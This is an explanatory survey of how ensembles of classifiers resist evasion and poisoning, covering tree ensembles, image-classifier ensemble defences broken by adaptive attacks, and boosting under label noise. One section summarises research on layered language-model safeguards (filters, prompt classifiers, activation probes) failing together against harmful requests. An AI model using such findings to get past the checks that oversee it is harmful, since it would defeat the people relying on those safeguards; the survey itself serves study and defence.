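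Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, attacked models that predict credit-card approval. Their method's main search needs only the predicted label, but the method also ranks features by their estimated influence on the prediction. The attack succeeded on 95.8 percent of inputs for XGBoost, 95.9 percent for a random forest and 95.7 percent for a single decision tree, so combining trees gave no visible protection. These rates don't show how much the records had to change, and a large enough change will fool almost any classifier.

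### Limits on what an attacker can change

Real features can't vary freely. A loan applicant can't have a negative salary, and the number of bytes in a network connection depends on the number of packets. Rajhans and Khawarev ignore such rules in their attacks and acknowledge that some of the altered records could not exist.

Rules of this kind mostly stop attacks that ignore them. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) tested random forests on four data sets. An attack that ignored the rules produced no valid evasions on three of the data sets and succeeded on 8.5 percent of inputs on the fourth, which contained phishing URLs. A search that took the rules into account succeeded on 31.9 percent of the URLs, and its success rate across the four data sets ranged from 5.4 to 41.5 percent. An attacker may not need a list of the rules, because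 *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, learns them from examples.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran a related search against both kinds of tree ensemble. They searched for small edits that satisfy the rules and lower the model's confidence in the right label. The table gives the percentage of cases in the attacked class that each model still classified correctly.

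| Data set | XGBoost before | XGBoost after | Forest before | Forest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | 67.9 | 10.3 | 64.6 | 27.5 |
| Phishing URLs | 97.4 | 16.3 | 95.9 | 48.3 |
| Hospital patients | 80.4 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 11.0 |

Even with the rules in force, both models lost more than half of their correct answers on credit applications and hospital patients, and XGBoost lost most of its correct answers on URLs. Tree ensembles had always been the weakest models on handwritten digits, but that was not always true here. On credit applications, five neural networks built for tabular data scored between 0.0 and 52.6 percent after the attack, and four of them did worse than XGBoost.

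*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigned costs to changes in a phishing site's features and found that successful evasions of XGBoost relied on changing a few influential, low-cost features. Limiting the model mainly to features of the site's infrastructure didn't solve the problem, because these still included the state of the site's security certificate. When the certificate could be improved at low cost, the median cost of evasion was between 1 and 2. Raising costs helped only when it eliminated the main low-cost ways to evade the model.

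The stump ensemble with five features behaves the same way. Lowering any two features is enough to evade it. If the owner makes three of the five impossible to change, the attacker can still lower the other two, so the L0 evasion distance remains two. Protecting a fourth makes evasion impossible, because the one remaining feature can turn only 14 votes.

### Boosting compared with bagging

Neither boosting nor bagging is consistently harder to evade. The random forest did better than XGBoost on phishing data in both recent comparisons, but worse on hospital patient data and UNSW-NB15. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that averaging many trees gives a forest smoother boundaries between labels, but that would not explain the cases where the forest did worse.

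The forest's lead on credit applications may also come from a weakness in the attack. Djilani and colleagues tested edits designed to fool one model on others. Edits designed for VIME, one of the neural networks, reduced the forest to 6.5 percent, compared with 27.5 percent under the attack aimed at the forest itself, so the direct attack had missed many evasions. The same edits reduced XGBoost to 10.2 percent, so the forest no longer had a lead.

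Edits designed for one model don't always work as well against another. On phishing URLs, the random forest still detected 78.8 percent of cases after edits designed for XGBoost, compared with 48.3 percent after edits designed for the forest itself. If a detector combined the two models, an attacker could design edits for both at once.

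## Do several different models resist an attacker who knows them all?

Combining different models doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will resist evasion. Attacks often transfer, meaning that an input designed to fool one model also fools others the attacker never examined. Transfer can be weak, though. On phishing URLs, edits designed to evade XGBoost worked much less well against a random forest. Such differences could help an ensemble if an input that fools one member doesn't fool the rest, but an attacker who knows every member doesn't need transfer, because they can search for an input that fools the combined output.

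Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The attacker changes an image so slightly that people barely notice, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers rate a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. As with the tree ensembles, any published figure is an upper limit.

### Why attacks transfer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, attribute the transfer of attacks between models to patterns that separately trained networks share. Image data sets contain patterns that correlate with the labels but mean nothing to people and are very sensitive to small changes in the pixels. These patterns improve accuracy on ordinary images, so networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same ones. An attacker who alters such a pattern can cause several networks to err at once.

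The usual attack relies on the gradient of a network's loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this for a set number of steps. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs also has a gradient, so the same procedure works on the whole ensemble. Inputs designed against several models at once are more likely to fool other models, according to *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*.

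### Early work on linear classifiers

In studies from 2010 and 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli looked for ways to combine linear classifiers to make them harder to evade. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) warn, based on this work, that an attacker who targets a property the members share can defeat the whole system with the same effort as defeating one member.

Three linear spam filters illustrate both the benefit and the warning. Each filter adds up the weights of the spam words in a message and blocks it if the total is 6 or more. The spammer's message contains all six spam words, so each filter scores it 12.

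| | Weight of words 1 and 2 | Weight of words 3 and 4 | Weight of words 5 and 6 | Words the spammer must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Filter B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Filter C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Removing words 1 and 2 lowers A's score to 4 but leaves B and C at 10, so an edit designed for one filter doesn't work on the others. A spammer who knows all three can still get through by removing four words, twice as many as it takes to evade A alone. If all three filters had relied on words 1 and 2, their average would have been the same as A's score, and removing those two words would have been enough.

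For images, as for the stumps, the benefit of using several models depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose three classifiers each read a separate third of the pixels, and changing every pixel in a third by 0.01 is just enough to fool its classifier. L∞ limits only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker can fool all three classifiers within the same limit needed to fool one. Under L2, fooling all three takes a change √3 ≈ 1.73 times as large as fooling one. The image experiments below all use L∞, except for the 2017 study described next.

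### Combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three defences that each combined several weaker ones. They sampled 100 test images from MNIST's handwritten digits or from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and kept those that the models classified correctly. They designed each attack with knowledge of the defence, which makes it adaptive, and measured the L2 size of its changes to the images.

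The first defence, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the image if the three predictions differ too much. Its inventors had reported a detection accuracy of 99.74 percent against ready-made attacks, but Warren He and colleagues evaded it on every image they tried. On images of digits, evading the combined defence took an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence. The combination therefore required a change only 23 percent larger than its best component did.

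On the colour photographs, the average change was 0.60 for the combination but 0.95 for colour reduction alone. An edit that passes the combined check will usually also fool the colour-reduced copy, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller edits. Comparing the average changes from such searches can therefore be misleading.

The second defence combined a network trained on all ten digits with 20 specialists. Each digit had two specialists, one covering the digits that attacks most often turned it into and the other covering the rest. The designers assumed that no attack could fool the general network and all the relevant specialists at once. For each image, He et al. picked a wrong digit at random and altered the image so that every network covering that digit classified it as that digit. The average change was 2.50, which was 81 percent more than was needed to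 fool a single classifier.

The third defence combined three detectors from separate teams and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. One detector was a network trained to tell altered images from originals, another did the same using the classifier's inner layers, and the last measured how unusual the values in the final hidden layer were. Evading the classifier and all three detectors took an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone. The table shows how often an edit designed to evade one detector also evaded the others.

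| Edit designed for | Passed the altered-image detector | Passed the inner-layer detector | Passed the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The final-layer detector therefore added almost nothing to the other two. Those two caught about half of each other's evasions, but that did little to stop an attacker who searched for edits that would pass all three. Someone testing with ready-made edits would miss this weakness, because the two detectors would seem usefully diverse.

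### Training the members to disagree

If members trained separately learn the same weaknesses, training them together might give them different ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets the members agree on the right label but rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong ones.

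For each training image, ADP takes the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong labels and rescales them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

D = det(MᵀM).

For two members this equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both spread their doubts in the same way and 1 if they have no wrong label in common. Training minimises

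(sum of the members' ordinary losses) − αH − β log D,

where α and β are fixed weights and H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the ensemble is uncertain. Without the entropy term, the best solution would be complete certainty, with no probability left on the wrong labels. With three members and ten labels, the ideal is for each member to use its own three wrong labels. Given a picture of a dog, one network might put its remaining probability on car, frog and ship, another on plane, truck and cat, and the third on bird, deer and horse.

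Pang and colleagues trained three networks this way on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's error on unaltered images was 6.56 percent, slightly lower than an ordinary ensemble's 6.78 percent. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy was 48.4 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for the ordinary ensemble.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested ADP in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using the original code and trained models. The original attack had run for only ten steps, and they strengthened it in stages.

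| Attack on ADP | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Followed by a different kind of attack | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves back towards the original. In the first results, two nearly identical attacks had given noticeably different accuracies, which suggested that neither had run for long enough.

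Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, using well-known techniques. Two of the others were also ensembles. In one, by Verma and Swami, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and each class has its own string of correct answers. The ensemble picks the class whose string is closest to the networks' answers, so a few wrong answers need not change the result. Its reported robust accuracy was 57 percent with changes of up to 0.031.

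That figure came from a numerical problem in the software. It took logarithms at several points in the calculation, which made the gradients useless to an attacker. This is called gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients don't show an attacker how to change the input. Tramèr and colleagues left out the logarithms when calculating gradients, and their attack brought the accuracy below 20 percent. When they made several attempts at each wrong label, it fell below 5 percent.

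The remaining ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different precisions. An attack that averaged the three networks' outputs and ran PGD on the average for 100 steps reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5 percent.

### Members with separate weaknesses

ADP had also failed at its more immediate goal of stopping attacks on one member from fooling the others. When Yang and colleagues attacked one member of an ADP ensemble, 60 to 70 percent of the successful attacks also fooled another. With GAL, a method that trains members to have gradients in different directions, more than 80 percent transferred between two of the three members. With Yang and colleagues' own method, DVERGE, only 3 to 6 percent transferred.

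1. Take two training images, such as a cat and a ship.
2. Make small changes to the ship until an inner layer of one member responds to it much as it does to the cat. People still see a ship.
3. Train the other members to label the altered image "ship", so that they learn not to rely on the same patterns as the first member.
4. Repeat this with new images, each time altering them for every member in turn.

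Even so, Yang and colleagues found that robustness was "still quite low" when the attacker knew all the members. They had expected this, because DVERGE makes the members' weaknesses different but doesn't remove them. The filters in the example above also have different weaknesses, and a spammer who knows those weaknesses can exploit two at once.

*TRS* (2021) adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each pair of ensemble members. The penalty encourages different gradients and a smooth loss, which limits the effect of small changes to an image.

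Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) re-tested all four methods in *MORA*. They argued that ordinary attacks make diverse ensembles look more robust than they are, because the members' gradients partly cancel when averaged. Their attack gives more weight to the members whose outputs would do most to change the ensemble's decision, and stops targeting members it has already fooled. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.01. The last column gives the original evaluation methods' results for eight members.

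| Method | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members | 8 members, original evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| GAL | 0.5% | 16.1% | 27.4% | 56.3% |
| TRS | 7.6% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 23.6% |
| DVERGE | 25.3% | 39.5% | 55.6% | 59.6% |

The attack often succeeded while most members were still right. If three members assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 to the correct label, two of them classify the image correctly, but the average is 0.38 and the ensemble gets it wrong. Majority voting prevents this failure, yet for most of the ensembles it was less robust than averaging.

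With eight members, DVERGE kept most of its reported accuracy against changes of up to 0.01, but that is only about a third of the usual limit for this data set. With changes of up to 0.02, most of the defences had robust accuracy at or near zero.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed an ensemble to resist an active attacker. They called their goal an "anti-Goodhart ensemble", citing Goodhart's law that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control.

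Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier receives several copies of an image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It is an ensemble of predictions from different layers of the same network. They had noticed that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly indicated a dog.

They combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one extreme member from deciding the result. Suppose two members each score an image 2 for dog and 1 for car, and a third, fooled by the attacker, scores it 0 for dog and 10 for car. Averaging gives 4 for car and 1.33 for dog. CrossMax works in three steps.

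1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores. The first two members now give dog 0 and car −1, and the third gives dog −10 and car 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest score that any member gives it. Both are already 0 here, so nothing changes.
3. Take the median score for each label, or a fixed rank such as the third highest. The medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so the answer is dog.

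Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their method with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031). They reported robust accuracy of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. This was close to or better than the best existing defences, although the method didn't train on attacked images. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could interpret, such as cat-like features when the target label was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that models with this property would generally be robust.

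In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the published code and attacked it on 100 test images from each data set.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed on a copy that uses a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
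| Also averaging gradients over the model's random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. CrossMax and the random noise made it hard to calculate how to change an image to fool the full model, but edits designed on the simpler copy also fooled it. A standard check would have revealed the problem. The last layer is retrained so that every image has a misclassified neighbour within the limit, and the attack is then tested on whether it can find one. The original attack found one in only 60 percent of cases.

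The result also counts against the proposed link between interpretable changes and robustness, since this model had interpretable changes but very little robustness. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the sample was small and the largest models in the original paper were not public.

The first version of the re-test had its own error. It ran several attack stages and measured each change from the previous stage's result, so the total change could be ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

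In these image results, all from 2024 or earlier, ADP, the error-correcting codes and EMPIR offer almost no protection against an informed attacker. GAL and TRS offer some protection against very small changes to an image, DVERGE offers more, and Ensemble everything everywhere offers a little against changes of the usual maximum size. Zhang and colleagues name adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, as the notable exception among defences of this kind.

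### Mixed ensembles of security detectors

The image ensembles combined networks of the same general type. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) also tested mixed ensembles of trees and neural networks, which security products use because different models suit different features. They compared 12 detectors under 15 attacks and 8 defences, on five data sets covering network intrusions, malware, encrypted malware traffic and Twitter spam. Their tests included rules for turning altered features back into a realistic file or connection.

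Their adaptive attacks combined several attack methods, or changes designed on several models, and adjusted the combination to the target. They concluded that neither ordinary ensembles nor existing ensemble defences are guaranteed to be more robust than single models, and that an adaptive attack can easily defeat a simple ensemble defence. Mixing trees with networks therefore didn't reliably stop these attacks.

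Zhang, Liu and Dong also proposed a defence that trains a model on inputs from several attacks and searches for the best weight for each. They report that it resists multiple attack methods and adaptive attacks at once. ADP and Ensemble everything everywhere also looked strong in their designers' tests, so an independent evaluation of this defence would be valuable.

### How often do two safeguards fail together?

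Companies often surround a language model with several safeguards, such as an input filter, a classifier for prompts and answers, and probes that read the model's internal activity. The argument is that one may catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed use a standard identity to calculate how much combining them helps.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each safeguard fails, and ρ the correlation between their failures. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For events that either happen or don't, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviations are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

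P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. If their failures have correlation ρ = 0.5, both fail together 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent, of the time. Correlation raises the joint failure rate just as it raises the variance of an average in the earlier formula. The second safeguard still nearly halves the failure rate, but someone who assumed independence would expect less than a fifth of the actual failures.

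Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of safeguards with different failure rates. If one safeguard fails on half of inputs and another on 10 percent, their correlation ρ can't exceed 0.33, even if the first fails on every input that the second fails on.

The identity applies when both safeguards receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that earlier work had often confused:

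- whether the same harmful requests can get past each safeguard when the attacker designs a separate prompt for each one,
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt,
- how often an attacker succeeds against the complete system.

The three spam filters show how different these quantities can be. A spammer who rewrites the message separately for each filter gets past each one, so the first quantity is as high as possible. None of those versions gets past either of the other filters, so the second quantity is zero. But a spammer who can remove four words always gets past the combined filter.

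Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open-weight language models, using 100 harmful requests from a benchmark. Safeguards can appear to share weaknesses just because some requests are easier to get answered than others, the same effect that gives the members' errors a correlation of 0.19 in the earlier example with easy and hard emails. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. Across the requests, success in the first run had a correlation of 0.62 with success in the second.

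None of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded that level. Five were above it by at most 0.026, but repeated estimates of the level differed by up to 0.094. The failures were far from independent, but the experiment couldn't show that the choice of safeguards was responsible. Among pairs that didn't include the classifier, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71 percent of the association between failures.

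Testing safeguards one at a time also made the complete system look better than it was. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate tests. The system also refused 83 percent of a set of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60 percent.

### How much does an ensemble raise the attacker's cost?

An ensemble can be useful even if a determined attacker can evade it. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model leaves a message unchanged if the necessary edits cost more than delivery is worth. Suppose removing a word costs 1 and a delivered message is worth 3. The spammer will evade one of the three linear filters, which costs 2, but not their average, which costs 4.

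Some ensembles have also beaten their best member in adaptive tests. On digits, evading feature squeezing required larger changes than evading either of its components, and DVERGE's robust accuracy more than doubled when the ensemble grew from three members to eight. *ATHENA* (2020) also supports large ensembles. It trains each member on images altered by a different transformation and observes that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every kind of attack, while members of a large and varied set can make up for each other's weaknesses. But withstanding existing attacks is easier than resisting one designed for the whole set, and the specialist ensemble that He and colleagues evaded already had 21 networks.

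Whether extra members help may depend on how robust each one already is. Yu and colleagues also tested DVERGE combined with adversarial training, with changes of up to 0.03. As the ensemble grew from three members to eight, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 83.8 to 86.7 percent, but robust accuracy fell from 42.7 to 39.4 percent. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when comparing the combination with adversarial training alone. The combination did better on ordinary images and transferred attacks but worse against larger changes by an attacker who knew the members. They suggest that the networks have limited capacity, so learning a variety of fragile patterns leaves less room for robust ones.

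## What if the adversary also supplies training data?

When spammers learn to evade a filter, its owner usually retrains it on their latest messages, so the spammers end up writing part of the training set. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, measured the effect on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how strongly it indicates spam. In his dictionary attack, the spammer sends emails full of ordinary words. The owner correctly labels them as spam, so the retrained filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. Adding 101 such emails to an initial training set of 10,000 messages made the filter unusable.

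Nelson also attacked a detector of unusual network traffic that retrained every week. The attacker added traffic and increased it by a fixed percentage each week, which changed what the detector treated as normal. With increases of 5 or 15 percent a week, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 percent took many weeks to work but were harder to notice, and they would look like gradual drift to a drift detector.

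Both of Nelson's targets were single models. In an ensemble, the damage from one bad example depends on how the members share the training data. Boosting can magnify the damage, while some forms of voting strictly limit it.

### How boosting magnifies a false label

In effect, AdaBoost divides the weight of each misclassified example by 2ε and the weight of every other example by 2(1 − ε), where ε is the latest member's weighted error.

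Suppose one of 1,000 training emails has a false label. Every member has a weighted error of 0.30, and at first every member classifies this email by its content, which counts as a mistake. Each round, the email's weight grows by a factor of 1/0.6 = 1.67, while the weight of an email that every member gets right shrinks by a factor of 1.4.

| Rounds completed | Share of weight on the mislabelled email | Share on an email that is always right |
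|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.100% |
| 4 | 0.77% | 0.026% |
| 8 | 6.0% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 45.9% | 0.002% |

After 12 rounds, a rule that contradicts the false label has a weighted error of at least 45.9 percent. To keep its error at 30 percent, the weak learner must return a rule that agrees with the false label, and that rule may also misclassify similar emails. If the weak learner keeps finding rules with 30 percent error, the training-error bound falls below 1/1,000 after 87 rounds. The ensemble then fits every training label, including the false one.

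### Random noise and convex potentials

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010, first presented in 2008) proves that even random mistakes in the labels can defeat boosting. The theorem covers boosters that choose voting weights to minimise the total of φ(yF(x)) over the training set, where y is the label, F(x) is the weighted sum of votes and φ is a convex potential. A convex potential never increases, slopes downwards at zero, approaches zero for large positive values and never gets flatter towards the left, so the penalty for a confident mistake can grow without limit. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^(−z), and LogitBoost, a common variant, uses a logarithmic function.

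For every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and ½, the theorem gives a set of four examples that a weighted vote of two members can classify perfectly. When random noise flips labels at that rate, the booster's vote misclassifies two of the four, which is no better than guessing.

The four examples all have the true label +1. Long and Servedio call one the "large margin" example, another the "puller", and the two identical ones the "penalizers". The members h₁ and h₂ output numbers between −1 and 1, and h₁ by itself classifies all four correctly. The table applies AdaBoost's potential to one version of this construction with 10 percent noise, which is equivalent to nine correctly labelled copies of each example and one mislabelled copy.

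| Example | Outputs of h₁ and h₂ | Score from 1.28h₁ | Score from 1.27h₁ + 2.01h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 and 0 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Puller | 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Penalizers (two) | 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average loss with noise | | 0.866 | 0.839 |

The weights 1.27 and 2.01 give the lowest possible loss, but they misclassify both penalizers. With this much noise, the ideal score for each example is ½ ln 9 = 1.10. h₁ alone would need a weight of 22 to give the puller and the penalizers that score. The mislabelled copy of the large-margin example would then have a loss of e²², more than three billion. The booster therefore keeps the weight of h₁ low and uses h₂ to raise the puller's score, which lowers the penalizers' scores.

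Long and Servedio tested a similar construction with 4,000 examples, 21 yes-or-no features and 10 percent noise. A simple majority vote of the features matched every true label. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost, which caps the weight of each example.

Stopping early doesn't protect these boosters. Rotating the four examples can place the bad solution on the axis of a single member, where the booster reaches it in the first round. Limiting the total voting weight also fails if the owner sets the limit before seeing the data. With small voting weights, the potential is almost a straight line, so raising the score of an example that is already classified correctly reduces the loss about as much as correcting a mistake. Long and Servedio leave open whether a limit chosen from the data could help, though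 they doubt it.

These failures don't contradict Bartlett and Traskin's proof that AdaBoost with early stopping approaches the lowest possible error. The proof assumes a set of members rich enough that their combinations can come close to any useful scoring rule. With only h₁ and h₂, the booster has to accept either many mistakes with a small loss each or a few with a large loss each.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, go further and attribute the failure to restricting the model to weighted votes of fixed members. They give a boosting algorithm that also minimises convex losses but can build decision trees, and prove that it learns the best possible predictor on Long and Servedio's data at any noise level below one half. A tree can send each of the three distinct examples to its own leaf and score each one 1.10. However, their analysis assumes the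 training set covers every possible input. On real mail, a tree can also give one unusual email its own leaf and memorise a false label.

### Limiting the weight of an example

If extreme weights cause the problem, the booster can cap them. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) gives the example of a weak learner that works as long as at most 10 percent of its data is bad. Suppose an adversary controls 1 percent of m training examples. If the booster can give a single example a weight of 20/m, the bad examples may make up 20 percent of the total weight, and the weak learner may fail. A cap of 10/m keeps their share to at most 10 percent, which the weak learner can tolerate.

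His algorithm, SmoothBoost, guarantees that no example's weight exceeds 1/(κm), where κ is the training error the owner will accept. For 1,000 emails and κ = 0.05, the limit is 2 percent of the total weight. The mislabelled email in the earlier example passes that level after six rounds. The guarantee covers malicious noise, in which an adversary may rewrite both the inputs and the labels of the examples it controls, so it applies to some forms of poisoning as well as to accidental errors.

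Even with the cap, an adversary who supplies a share η of the examples can control up to η/κ of the weight. An owner who wants a lower error has to accept a higher cap, and so can tolerate less poisoned data. SmoothBoost may also need many more rounds. With an edge of 0.1 and κ = 0.05, its bound is about 4,200 rounds, compared with 150 for AdaBoost on clean data. A cap is useful only if the weak learner can handle the bad data that remains, as MadaBoost's 27 percent error suggests.

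*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) extends the guarantee to an adversary who inspects the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. It shows how to turn a weak learner that tolerates malicious noise into a strong learner that tolerates this more damaging noise.

Yoav Freund's BrownBoost stops fitting examples that members repeatedly get wrong. Its potential function is not convex, so the theorem doesn't apply. An example's weight falls again once it is far enough on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The owner sets in advance how much training error to accept. Experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) support Freund's claim that BrownBoost withstands random noise. The danger is that it will also stop fitting rare emails with correct labels.

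The "unhinged" loss, φ(z) = 1 − z, also avoids extreme weights, by keeping them constant. Random noise doesn't change which classifier minimises this loss, but *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a simple data set on which that classifier has an error of one half even without noise. With constant weights, the weak learner can return the same rule in every round, so the ensemble may never correct that rule's mistakes.

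Some boosters don't use voting weights. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, combine weak rules in a branching program, a flowchart whose branches can rejoin. Under random label noise, the program's error can come arbitrarily close to the noise rate. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can guarantee an error below that rate. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, achieve a similar error when the chance of a false label varies between examples but never exceeds a known limit below one half.

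### Recent tests on noisy and poisoned labels

Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) propose RMBoost in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*. It limits every score F(x) to between −½ and ½ and maximises the average of yF(x), minus a penalty on large voting weights. Flipping one of n labels can then change the average by at most 1/n. They compared RMBoost with eight other boosting methods on eight data sets. The table shows the average results for four of the nine methods.

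| Method | Error with original labels | Error with 10% of labels flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% |

AdaBoost lost about four percentage points, far less than in Long and Servedio's construction, so their theorem describes a worst case rather than typical behaviour. Mazuelas and Álvarez also simulated an adversary who flips the labels of the training examples with the largest margins. On credit data, AdaBoost's error rose quickly as the share of flipped labels grew, and faster than under random noise, while RMBoost's rose only slightly. Unlike Nelson's spammer, this adversary can't add emails or change their words.

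*ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish false labels from difficult examples in gradient-boosted trees. The method records the sign of each example's residual in every round and gives less weight to examples with an irregular sequence of signs. The paper reports better accuracy than leading boosting methods on noisy data, but explicitly excludes adversarial noise, which tends to produce regular sequences. The mislabelled email in the earlier example has a residual of the same sign for 12 rounds, so this method would not reduce its weight.

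The signs also depend on the loss. With the logistic loss in Su and colleagues' theory, the residual always has the same sign as the label, so every sequence of signs is constant and uninformative. Under squared error, a prediction can overshoot its target, so the signs can vary.

### One example, one vote

Voting can limit the effect of poisoned data if each training example reaches only one ensemble member. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use this idea to prove that a limited amount of poisoning will not change a given prediction.

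1. Apply a fixed formula, called a hash function, to each training example. The result assigns the example to one of k groups. For images, the formula can be as simple as adding up the pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k.
2. Train one member on each group, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples, so that the same group always produces the same member.
3. Classify a new input by the label with the most votes, with a fixed rule for ties.

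Each email's group must depend only on the email itself. If the owner assigned emails to groups in order of arrival, one inserted email could move all the later ones into different groups and change every member of the ensemble.

Suppose 1,000 members vote 600 to 400 that an email is spam. Each inserted training example changes one group, so at worst it moves one vote from "spam" to "not spam" and reduces the lead by two. After 99 insertions the vote is still at least 501 to 499. The hundredth could produce a tie, so the certificate is 99 if ties go to "not spam" and 100 if they go to "spam". In general, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead is reduced by one before halving.

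Removing an example also counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because it removes the old version from one group and may insert the new one into another. The 600 to 400 vote therefore tolerates 99 inserted emails but only 49 altered ones. If the adversary can change only labels, the owner can form groups without using the labels, so each false label affects only one group and the vote tolerates 99 of them.

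The proof does not rely on a distribution P, and it holds even if the adversary knows the hash function, all the members and the email being classified. But the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is the same as it would have been without the poison. Whether that prediction is correct still depends on how well the clean data represent later mail.

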